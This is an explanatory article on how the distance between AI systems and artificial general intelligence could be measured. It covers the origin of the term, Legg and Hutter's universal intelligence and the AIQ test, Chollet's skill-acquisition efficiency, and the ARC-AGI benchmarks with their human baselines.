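# Estimating the distance to artificial general intelligence from a definition of intelligence

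## What does it mean to measure how far AI is from AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers have not agreed on a test for whether such a system exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society compared the model's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

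Those statements left out what we need to measure how far AI is from AGI: a definition of intelligence, a test based on that definition, and the scores of people and machines on that test. The distance to AGI, in this sense, is the difference between their scores. Converting that difference into a number of years takes a further step.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He warned that arms production fully automated by advanced AI would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in essentially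 any operation where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed.

The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for better ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years later.

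The book described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Unlike Gubrud's version, which compared systems with the human brain, this description makes no reference to humans, so it gives no threshold for measuring whether a system has enough of these abilities.

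Goertzel had doubts about the name "artificial general intelligence" from the start. He wrote that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

### What intelligence is, and how much of it counts

As evidence of the confusion, Goertzel pointed to *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. It gathers about seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, and his colleague Roger Schank as "getting better over time". The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests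 measure, a definition that leaves no way to ask whether the tests are any good.

Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, meant the same thing, and they picked out three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

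Aguilera Briones (2026), in the single-author preprint *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same literature. He argues that the leading modern approaches measure different quantities, so they cannot be rival estimates of one. The two readings can be reconciled, because Legg and Hutter compared the wording of definitions, which does converge, while Aguilera Briones is concerned with what happens when the definitions are tested. Two definitions may both require "human level" performance while one is tested by counting finished tasks and the other by measuring how efficiently a system learns, and a system could pass one test and fail the other.

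Nearly all the entries in the collection define intelligence, a property that a system can have more or less of. A definition of AGI must also specify how much intelligence is enough, and across how wide a range of abilities, much as doctors define fever by choosing a threshold on the temperature scale. Schank's "getting better over time" defines only the property, so a chess program that improves with practice satisfies it, even though nobody would call that program AGI.

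*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of the second sort. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Versatility is the breadth of the AI's abilities, proficiency is their level, and the well-educated adult is the standard of comparison.

The standard someone chooses for AGI can determine how far away it seems before any testing starts. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts that Huang had earlier told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. His standard then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Someone whose standard was building Nvidia would have concluded from the same facts that AGI was a long way off.

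### From a definition to a gap

The step from a definition to a test is the operationalization: somebody decides which tasks to set, how to run them and how to score them. Legg and Hutter found, in their longer paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007), that with many proposals it is hard to tell whether the author meant a test, a formal definition or something in between. The difference matters all the same, because a good definition can lead to a bad test. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences with four levels:

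- the background concept, meaning everything people have in mind when they use a word such as "intelligence"
- the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition
- the measurement instrument, for instance a test
- the measurements themselves

They observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. This produces a score without a statement of what it measures.

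The measurement also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Proposals differ on which group to use. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower bar than Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues also want the people to get the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, has a checklist that would also work here. It covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's.

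The gap is the difference between the two scores. For AGI there will be many gaps, one for each ability the definition covers, and someone must decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

### One ability, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, include the ability to recall a list after a day in their framework under long-term memory storage, which they define as stably acquiring, consolidating and storing new information from recent experience. Their sample question is a request to be reminded of the grocery list.

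A researcher could turn this into a test as follows. On Monday the system reads twenty unrelated words once, then spends the rest of the day on other work. On Tuesday the researcher asks it for the words, in any order, and counts the correct ones. She gives 200 adults the same test, without pen or paper. Suppose the median adult recalls nine words and the system recalls three (all figures in this example are invented). The gap is then six words.

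She could report that result in several ways. The system is 30 percentage points behind on the twenty-word scale, and it has reached a third of the median human score. If it did better than eight of the 200 adults, it is at the 4th percentile, the kind of figure Burnell and colleagues favour because it places the system within the spread of human performance. All three figures are correct, but "33%" and "4%" on their own would give readers very different impressions of the same system. Generative AI systems also vary between runs, so a careful researcher would repeat the test many times with different lists and state the uncertainty.

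If she fixes the lists, the delay and the scoring rule so that others can run the test on other systems, she has a benchmark. Well-known benchmarks include ImageNet, for recognising what is in a picture, and MATH, for mathematical problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that each covers a narrow capability, and that a high score on either shows specialization rather than generality.

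Once the lists are published, the twenty words may end up in the text that AI developers use to train their models, since much of it comes from the internet. A model could then recite the words on Tuesday without having retained anything from Monday. This problem is called contamination. Testers usually guard against it with a held-out test, whose items they keep private so that no system can have trained on them.

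A harder problem comes from the harness, the software that manages the model's tools, its memory and the text it has in view. If the harness lets the system save notes to a file, the system can write down the twenty words on Monday, open the file on Tuesday and score twenty out of twenty. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, would not accept this as memory. He thinks many current systems fake persistence with very long inputs or outside retrieval. Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on the mechanism. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, on how well it keeps track of information over time. They concede that this has an odd consequence, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

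Which of them is right depends on why the definition included memory. For someone who needs the groceries, the file works as well as remembering. But if the definition includes recall as a sign that a system can learn from experience in general, a twenty-word file is weak evidence of that ability. The issue is construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

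Giving the people notepads, as the rule of equal tools requires, makes the comparison fair again, but then they score twenty as well. The test now measures note-taking, and it is saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between test-takers.

Harness effects can be large. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, ran GPT-6 Astra on one of its benchmarks under two harnesses, one of which preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The AGI Society reports that the two scores differed by about 37 points on a 100-point scale.

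### Why a gap is not a date

Predicting when a gap will close requires a rate of progress, which a single test result can't provide. Suppose the system in the example recalled one word a year ago and recalls three today. It will reach the human median of nine in three years if it gains two words a year, but in only one year if its score triples annually. The two results fit both growth patterns equally well, so choosing between them requires more measurements or a theory of what drives the improvement.

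Public statements about AGI give the distance either as a fraction or in years. Brockman told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He named no test on which AGI would score 100, and the fraction doesn't show whether the remaining work will be quick or slow. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives his estimate in years. He defines AGI as a machine that can do everything the human mind can do, and within a single year he shortened his estimate from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, as Mint reports in *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. An estimate in years depends on an assumed rate of progress, so when it shrinks, the number alone doesn't show whether the gap turned out smaller or progress sped up.

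### Four kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by their unit of achievement. These units include task performance, economic substitution, a profile of abilities and the efficiency of acquiring skills. He also includes a sceptical position that has no unit. Four kinds of definition cover most ways of measuring the distance to AGI.

Legg and Hutter's definition is the oldest of the four in its precise form, and it borrows its terms from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, which developers also use for current AI models, a program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. OpenAI's definition is the most commercial. It describes AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke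 predicted the rise of AGI* (2026).

| Kind of definition | What it counts | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across environments | The reward an agent can expect over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Efficiency of learning | How well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks | The AI researcher François Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency |
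| Profile of human abilities | Performance on separate cognitive abilities such as memory, reasoning and perception, each compared with people's | The frameworks of Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues |
| Work performed | How much economically valuable work a system does better than people | OpenAI's definition of AGI |

Definitions based on a profile of human abilities or a comparison with human work already include a human reference point. Reward and learning efficiency could in principle be computed for any agent, including one unlike any person, so someone has to measure humans on the same scale before either can yield a distance to AGI.

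## Can a mathematical definition of intelligence yield a distance?

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then replaces each part of that definition with a mathematical object. This gives any agent a single number, its universal intelligence. If we had that number for people and for an AI system, we would have a distance to AGI.

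### From a sentence to an equation

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

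The reward alone conveys the goal to the agent. A tester can't assume that every agent understands instructions, so Legg and Hutter borrowed the animal trainer's method of rewarding the desired behaviour. Almost any task fits this format once somebody specifies when the reward arrives.

The agent's success in an environment is V, its expected total reward. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a chosen rate. But each rate would give a different measure of intelligence, so Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V therefore lies between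 0 and 1.

For the "wide range" they took every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, such as the coin game. There are infinitely many, so they could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

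They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has a high K because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. An environment with complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

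The universal intelligence of an agent π is then the weighted sum of its rewards over all the environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

### Two agents in three environments

An invented example with only three environments shows how the sum behaves.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.2500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
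| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0313 | 0.0625 |
| Third | 8 | 0.0039 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| Total | | | | | 0.281 | 0.191 |

Agent A scores higher overall, although B does better in both of the more complex environments. A perfect agent would score 0.316, which is 0.035 more than A and 0.125 more than B. If B were a person and A a program, the program would count as above human level even though it earned no reward in the third environment.

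The real sum has infinitely many terms, so Legg and Hutter could only reason about which agents would score higher. They placed an agent that acts at random near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which action has brought a reward after which observation would score higher. The program's score rises if it has a longer memory or plans two steps ahead instead of one. Legg and Hutter wrote that it is usually hard to prove which of two more sophisticated agents has the higher score.

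### AIXI and the top of the scale

The highest-scoring agent would start by considering every computable environment it might be in, giving each a probability of 2^(−K). After each observation, it would lower the probability of environments that didn't match what it saw. It would then work through all possible futures and choose the action with the greatest expected reward. Hutter had already defined this agent, which he called AIXI. It achieves the maximum score almost by construction, because Υ averages rewards using the weights 2^(−K), and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that same average.

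Nobody can build AIXI, or calculate Υ exactly for agents in general, because K is not computable. Finding the shortest program for something means trying the shorter candidates, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish, so a search can keep finding shorter programs but can't, in general, establish that it has found the shortest. Even with the values of K, working through all possible futures would take too much computation to be practical.

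Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against their definition. They compared it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Any practical test for randomness looks for a limited number of patterns. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them. They thought a definition should state the ideal and tests should approximate it.

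AIXI's score is the wrong endpoint for a distance to AGI, because AGI requires only human-level intelligence and AIXI is the best agent that could exist in theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of our environment outperform AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, though.

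People resemble the driving system in this respect. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. They wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and said this was difficult to know without experiments.

### A test made of random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the equation into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of environments. To draw an environment, the computer generates random bits until they form a complete program. A given program of L bits has probability 2^(−L) of being generated, so the sampling favors short programs without calculating K. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over the sampled programs.

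The reference machine was BF, a programming language with just eight symbols, extended with a ninth that writes a random value. On each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, from −100 to +100, and an observation. For instance, a very short program might copy the agent's last action into the reward, so that the agent gets the most reward by always choosing the highest-numbered action. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

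Some programs never finish, and Legg and Veness dealt with this by discarding any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They then tested six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a form of Q-learning, a method from 1989 that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) extends this by passing credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
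- HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a workable approximation to AIXI, which learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents' scores rose in the order of the list, as Legg and Veness had expected, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. With fewer cycles, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model took longer to learn. An AIQ therefore measures an agent after a certain amount of practice, and that amount can affect how far apart two agents score, and even which one scores higher.

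Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. His results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents agreed well with the originals, but his values for MC-AIXI differed. Legg and Veness had found that the number of available actions made no qualitative difference, whereas he found that it had some effect. He judged the test reliable overall, but cautioned that its results depend on the reference machine and the settings, and that its environments may be too simple to reveal differences between agents.

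A later study gives some support to his worry about complexity. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), two deep reinforcement-learning methods, which train neural networks to choose actions. The agents differed widely after short training. PPO learned faster than VPG, and both started with lower scores than Q-learning, but all of them reached a similar maximum with enough training.

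That result may mean that the newer methods are no more general than Q-learning once all have had enough practice. It may also mean that the sampled environments are so simple that any competent learner eventually gets most of the available reward, which would put these agents near the test's maximum score. The second possibility would matter more for measuring distance, because a test too easy to distinguish Q-learning from PPO would probably also fail to distinguish PPO from a person.

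### The missing human score

In August 2010 Legg described an early version of AIQ at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the talk, suggested that with a few more months of work Legg could plot the AIQ of the best program in each year alongside the AIQ of some smart humans. The graph would show whether progress had been steady and, if so, when the trend was likely to cross the human level.

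The blogger hoped that a mathematical definition of intelligence would yield a distance, but Legg had not announced such a result. The only human data in the post comes from one person who tried a small part of the test. That person found some environments easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand, and the post gives no score. The published AIQ experiments by Legg and Veness, Vadinský, and Vadinský and Zeman compared reinforcement-learning programs with one another, so they provide neither a human reference point nor a score for a language model. Without those, there is no AIQ distance to extrapolate.

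A complete human score would be hard to get. In their main comparison, Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples of 100,000 cycles each for most agents, or a billion cycles per agent. A person who took one action per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years. A tester could cut this to 100 environments with 1,000 cycles each, or about 28 hours, but the estimate would be much noisier, and the machines would have to take the same short version. Fatigue would not limit a language model, but a billion separate decisions by a large model would be expensive.

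Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed an "anytime" test to deal with the shortage of time. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs. The test adapts the environments to the examinee's level, so a capable examinee need not spend hours on trivial ones. It is meant for any subject, whether a person, an animal or a program, including very slow and very fast ones.

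A small sample needs well-chosen environments, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set conditions on which ones to admit. The environments must distinguish better agents from worse ones, respond immediately to what the agent does, and balance rewards and penalties so that scores from different environments can be combined fairly. The researchers worked out four versions of the test, which differ in whether it can be stopped early and whether it takes the agent's speed into account.

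*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes why ordinary IQ tests do not work as a measure of machine intelligence, even though human scores already exist. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote some simple programs to take IQ tests, and the programs scored about as well as a person. The questions in an IQ test sample general abilities that the test-taker is assumed to have, and a program written only to answer such questions does not have them.

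Researchers have given people tests from the same mathematical family as AIQ. One is Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and grades each item by its complexity. Legg and Hutter reported that its results for humans were intuitively reasonable, but they objected that the test leaves out exploration, because the examinee only observes a sequence and never acts.

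In the other comparison, which was interactive, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in 2011 tested people and a Q-learning algorithm using a simplified test based on Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's proposal. The environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the algorithm.

Taken literally, this means that the distance to human intelligence had already reached zero in 2011, with an algorithm from 1989. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so the test is presumably at fault. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. A test free of human bias can leave out what people are good at. People rely on their knowledge of objects, language and other people in daily life, but it is of little use in a nine-state maze of random links.

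### Which computer counts as neutral?

K depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of the translator, a fixed number of bits. This is harmless for many purposes, but it matters in the formula for Υ because K appears in an exponent. If a change of machine adds ten bits to the complexity of an environment, the environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024.

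A much smaller change can alter the result of the toy example. If the first environment takes 4 bits to describe on a second machine instead of 2, and nothing else changes, A's score falls to 0.094 and B's to 0.098, so B is now the more intelligent agent.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) called the measure "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had co-authored the original definition. To show how much the choice of weights can affect scores, they constructed an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. They gave this environment 0.999 of the total weight and left 0.001 for all the others. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

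A machine with such weights could be fairly simple. It could reserve its shortest programs for the trick environment and require a ten-bit prefix on the programs for all other environments, which would scale their weights by 2^(−10), or about 0.001.

Another of their constructions works for any computable policy. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and stops all reward as soon as it deviates. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing. The same method can push AIXI, which is optimal only for its own reference machine, close to the minimum score on another.

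Allowing only reasonable machines would require a definition of them, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank universal machines by how easily each simulates the others, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard.

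Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple. Legg and Veness also offered some practical evidence. BF, the first and only reference machine they tried, put the agents in a sensible order, and that order held when they changed the number of symbols, the output layout and the computing limit. They acknowledged that this was a single data point, and all their variants were versions of BF.

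Leike and Hutter's theorem is about the worst case, which may never arise when someone chooses the language in good faith. But the experiments checked only whether the agents' ranking stayed the same, and a distance also requires the sizes of the gaps between agents to be stable. Until somebody finds similar gaps on several quite different machines, a distance in universal intelligence will depend on the machine used to measure it. That would be tolerable if researchers adopted one standard machine, though they would have to defend the choice.

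Legg and Veness suggested that researchers could choose a reference machine whose likely environments resemble the problems an agent would meet in the real world. Such a machine would be more complex and could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. People's knowledge of the physical world would then count in their favour. But the machine would be far harder to build, and its designers' assumptions about the world would influence every score.

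### The weight on simple environments

An environment whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has a weight of roughly 10^(−301). A realistic simulation of an office job would need far more bits. Whether an agent can do any particular job that people care about therefore barely affects its universal intelligence, and an agent can only score well if its abilities carry over to a huge number of environments.

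The weights must be somewhat uneven, because an infinite set of environments can't all have the same positive weight and still give a finite sum. Some people object to the definition on the basis of the No Free Lunch theorem, by which, roughly, no method beats any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply, because their weights are unequal.

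Complex environments also have more total weight than the toy example suggests. That example had one environment at each level of complexity, but there are many more long programs than short ones, which partly offsets the halving. When Legg and Veness sampled legal BF environments, only about 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a substantial share had twenty or more. By thirty symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them. The test therefore includes complex environments, but they are complex in the way random code is, which need not have much in common with negotiating a contract or diagnosing an illness.

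Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter had. This would help agent B, but complex environments are not always difficult. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives every agent the full reward, even one that does nothing. Giving complex environments more weight makes a test harder only if those environments also discriminate between agents, which is one of the conditions Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imposed.

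### Computation at no charge

Υ does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. A program that needed a planet-sized computer for each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves on a phone. Several other definitions do take limited resources into account. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

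Legg and Hutter considered clauses about limited computation either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. If limits on computation are a fact of nature, every real agent is already subject to them. If a new kind of computer removed those limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, immensely capable machines were intelligent. Nor, they argued, would a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They even accepted as intelligent an agent that looked up every action in a huge table, provided that it performed well across the whole range of environments.

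Their argument is persuasive about what the word "intelligence" means, but it creates a problem for measuring distance, because developers can raise a system's score by buying more computing power. When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI run more simulations before each action, its AIQ rose consistently, although its algorithm was the same. The gap between such a system and a person could shrink in the same way, so a reported distance would need to state the computing budget.

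Υ depends on how quickly an agent learns, since the agent can't recover reward it misses while learning. But the reward total also depends on what the agent knew at the start, including whatever its designers built in. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency separates learning speed from this prior knowledge.

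## How far is AI if intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet uses the history of computer chess to argue that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. People play chess with general abilities, but a machine can use shortcuts that are useless for anything else. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning, including planning, memory and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of that, and its success taught researchers little except how to build a chess program.

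Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He describes it informally as the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills at worthwhile tasks that involve some uncertainty.

### Two ways to buy skill

Priors are what a system knows before it starts a task, and a developer can raise the system's skill by building in more of them. Chollet imagines an engineer who solves an IQ question and writes the solution as a program. The program answers the question correctly, but the engineer's intelligence produced the solution.

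Developers can also increase a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations along with the right action for each. In a new situation, the system finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. With unlimited data, even this crude system could master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough. It would still be useless in a different game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way.

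A fair measure therefore has to give a system less credit for the same performance if it relied on more priors or more data. It also has to exclude tasks in which the test merely repeats the training.

### The formula

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet used the length K of the shortest program that produces something. He also needed a conditional version, K(S | X), which is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input. It is small if X already contains most of S.

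Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and let "start" be the learning system before any training. Three quantities describe how the system comes to master the task, each as a proportion of the length of S:

- **Priors**, P = (K(S) − K(S | start)) / K(S). This is how much of the solution the system contains at the outset. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task adds almost nothing.
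- **Experience**, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up over the steps. If a fast learner masters a task in ten steps, further repetition costs it nothing. A slow learner that needs a hundred steps pays for all of them.
- **Generalization difficulty**, GD = K(S | start, R) / K(S), where R is the shortest program that would have got everything right in training. This is how much of the solution is still missing from R and the initial system together.

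Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the training data is not enough for the test. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short rule, answering "true" for anything above zero, fits both points but fails on the test point −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded.

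The intelligence of the system is then:

I = average over tasks of [ v × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here v is the value of reaching the required skill, C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses in which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at one task, with v and p(C) both equal to 1. The figures are invented.

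| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Slow learner | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Program with the solution nearly built in | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

All three would rank equally on a test of skill, but Chollet's formula scores the fast learner about fifteen times higher than the program that started with most of the answer.

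Nobody can calculate these values exactly for real systems, because K is not computable. But Chollet's definition has a human reference point, which universal intelligence lacked. He rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents and argued that human intelligence is specialised, much as an athlete's body is fit for many sports but not for life on Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore tied the measure to tasks that matter to people, and wanted machines compared with people who start from similar priors.

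Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an article written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. If a physician has stopped learning but can still diagnose rare diseases, most people would call that ability intelligence, while Chollet would call it skill.

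### An ARC task

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which later became ARC-AGI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the test-taker sees two worked examples. Each starts as a grid with red line segments. In the finished grid, cyan diamonds surround the segments, with the red lines as their axes of symmetry. The test-taker then has to produce the finished version of a new grid with red lines. It has two attempts, and a single wrong cell counts as failure.

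The design tries to limit how much prior knowledge and experience can raise a score. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children usually have before the age of four. Each task gives only a few examples, typically three. Every task follows a different rule, and the official test tasks are private, so memorising earlier answers should not help.

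ARC-AGI does not calculate the formula, however. The score on its first two versions is the percentage of tasks solved, which measures skill under conditions meant to make that skill hard to gain through built-in knowledge or extensive training alone.

### What the three versions test

Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, need only one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but longer chains of steps, rules that depend on context, and symbols whose meaning the test-taker must work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version, reports that the average ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds and the average ARC-AGI-2 task about 300.

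ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go".

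ARC Prize describes all three versions as 100% solvable by humans. This is a statement about the tasks, and an individual person usually scores lower:

- On ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and solved all of them between them. Paid online workers averaged 77% on a public set, in a New York University study that Vahdati and colleagues cite.
- On ARC-AGI-2, at least two people solved every task. The average test-taker scored 60%.
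- On ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed.

How far AI appears to be from AGI on ARC-AGI-2 depends heavily on which human score it is compared with. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%, which was 31 points below what people could do collectively but nearly 9 points above the average person.

### Scoring efficiency

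The third version comes closer to Chollet's definition because it counts actions, and a player who wins an unfamiliar game in fewer actions has needed less experience of it. For each level the AI completes, ARC Prize gives it a score of (h/a)², where h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and a is the number the AI took. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky exploit can't distort the total. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%.

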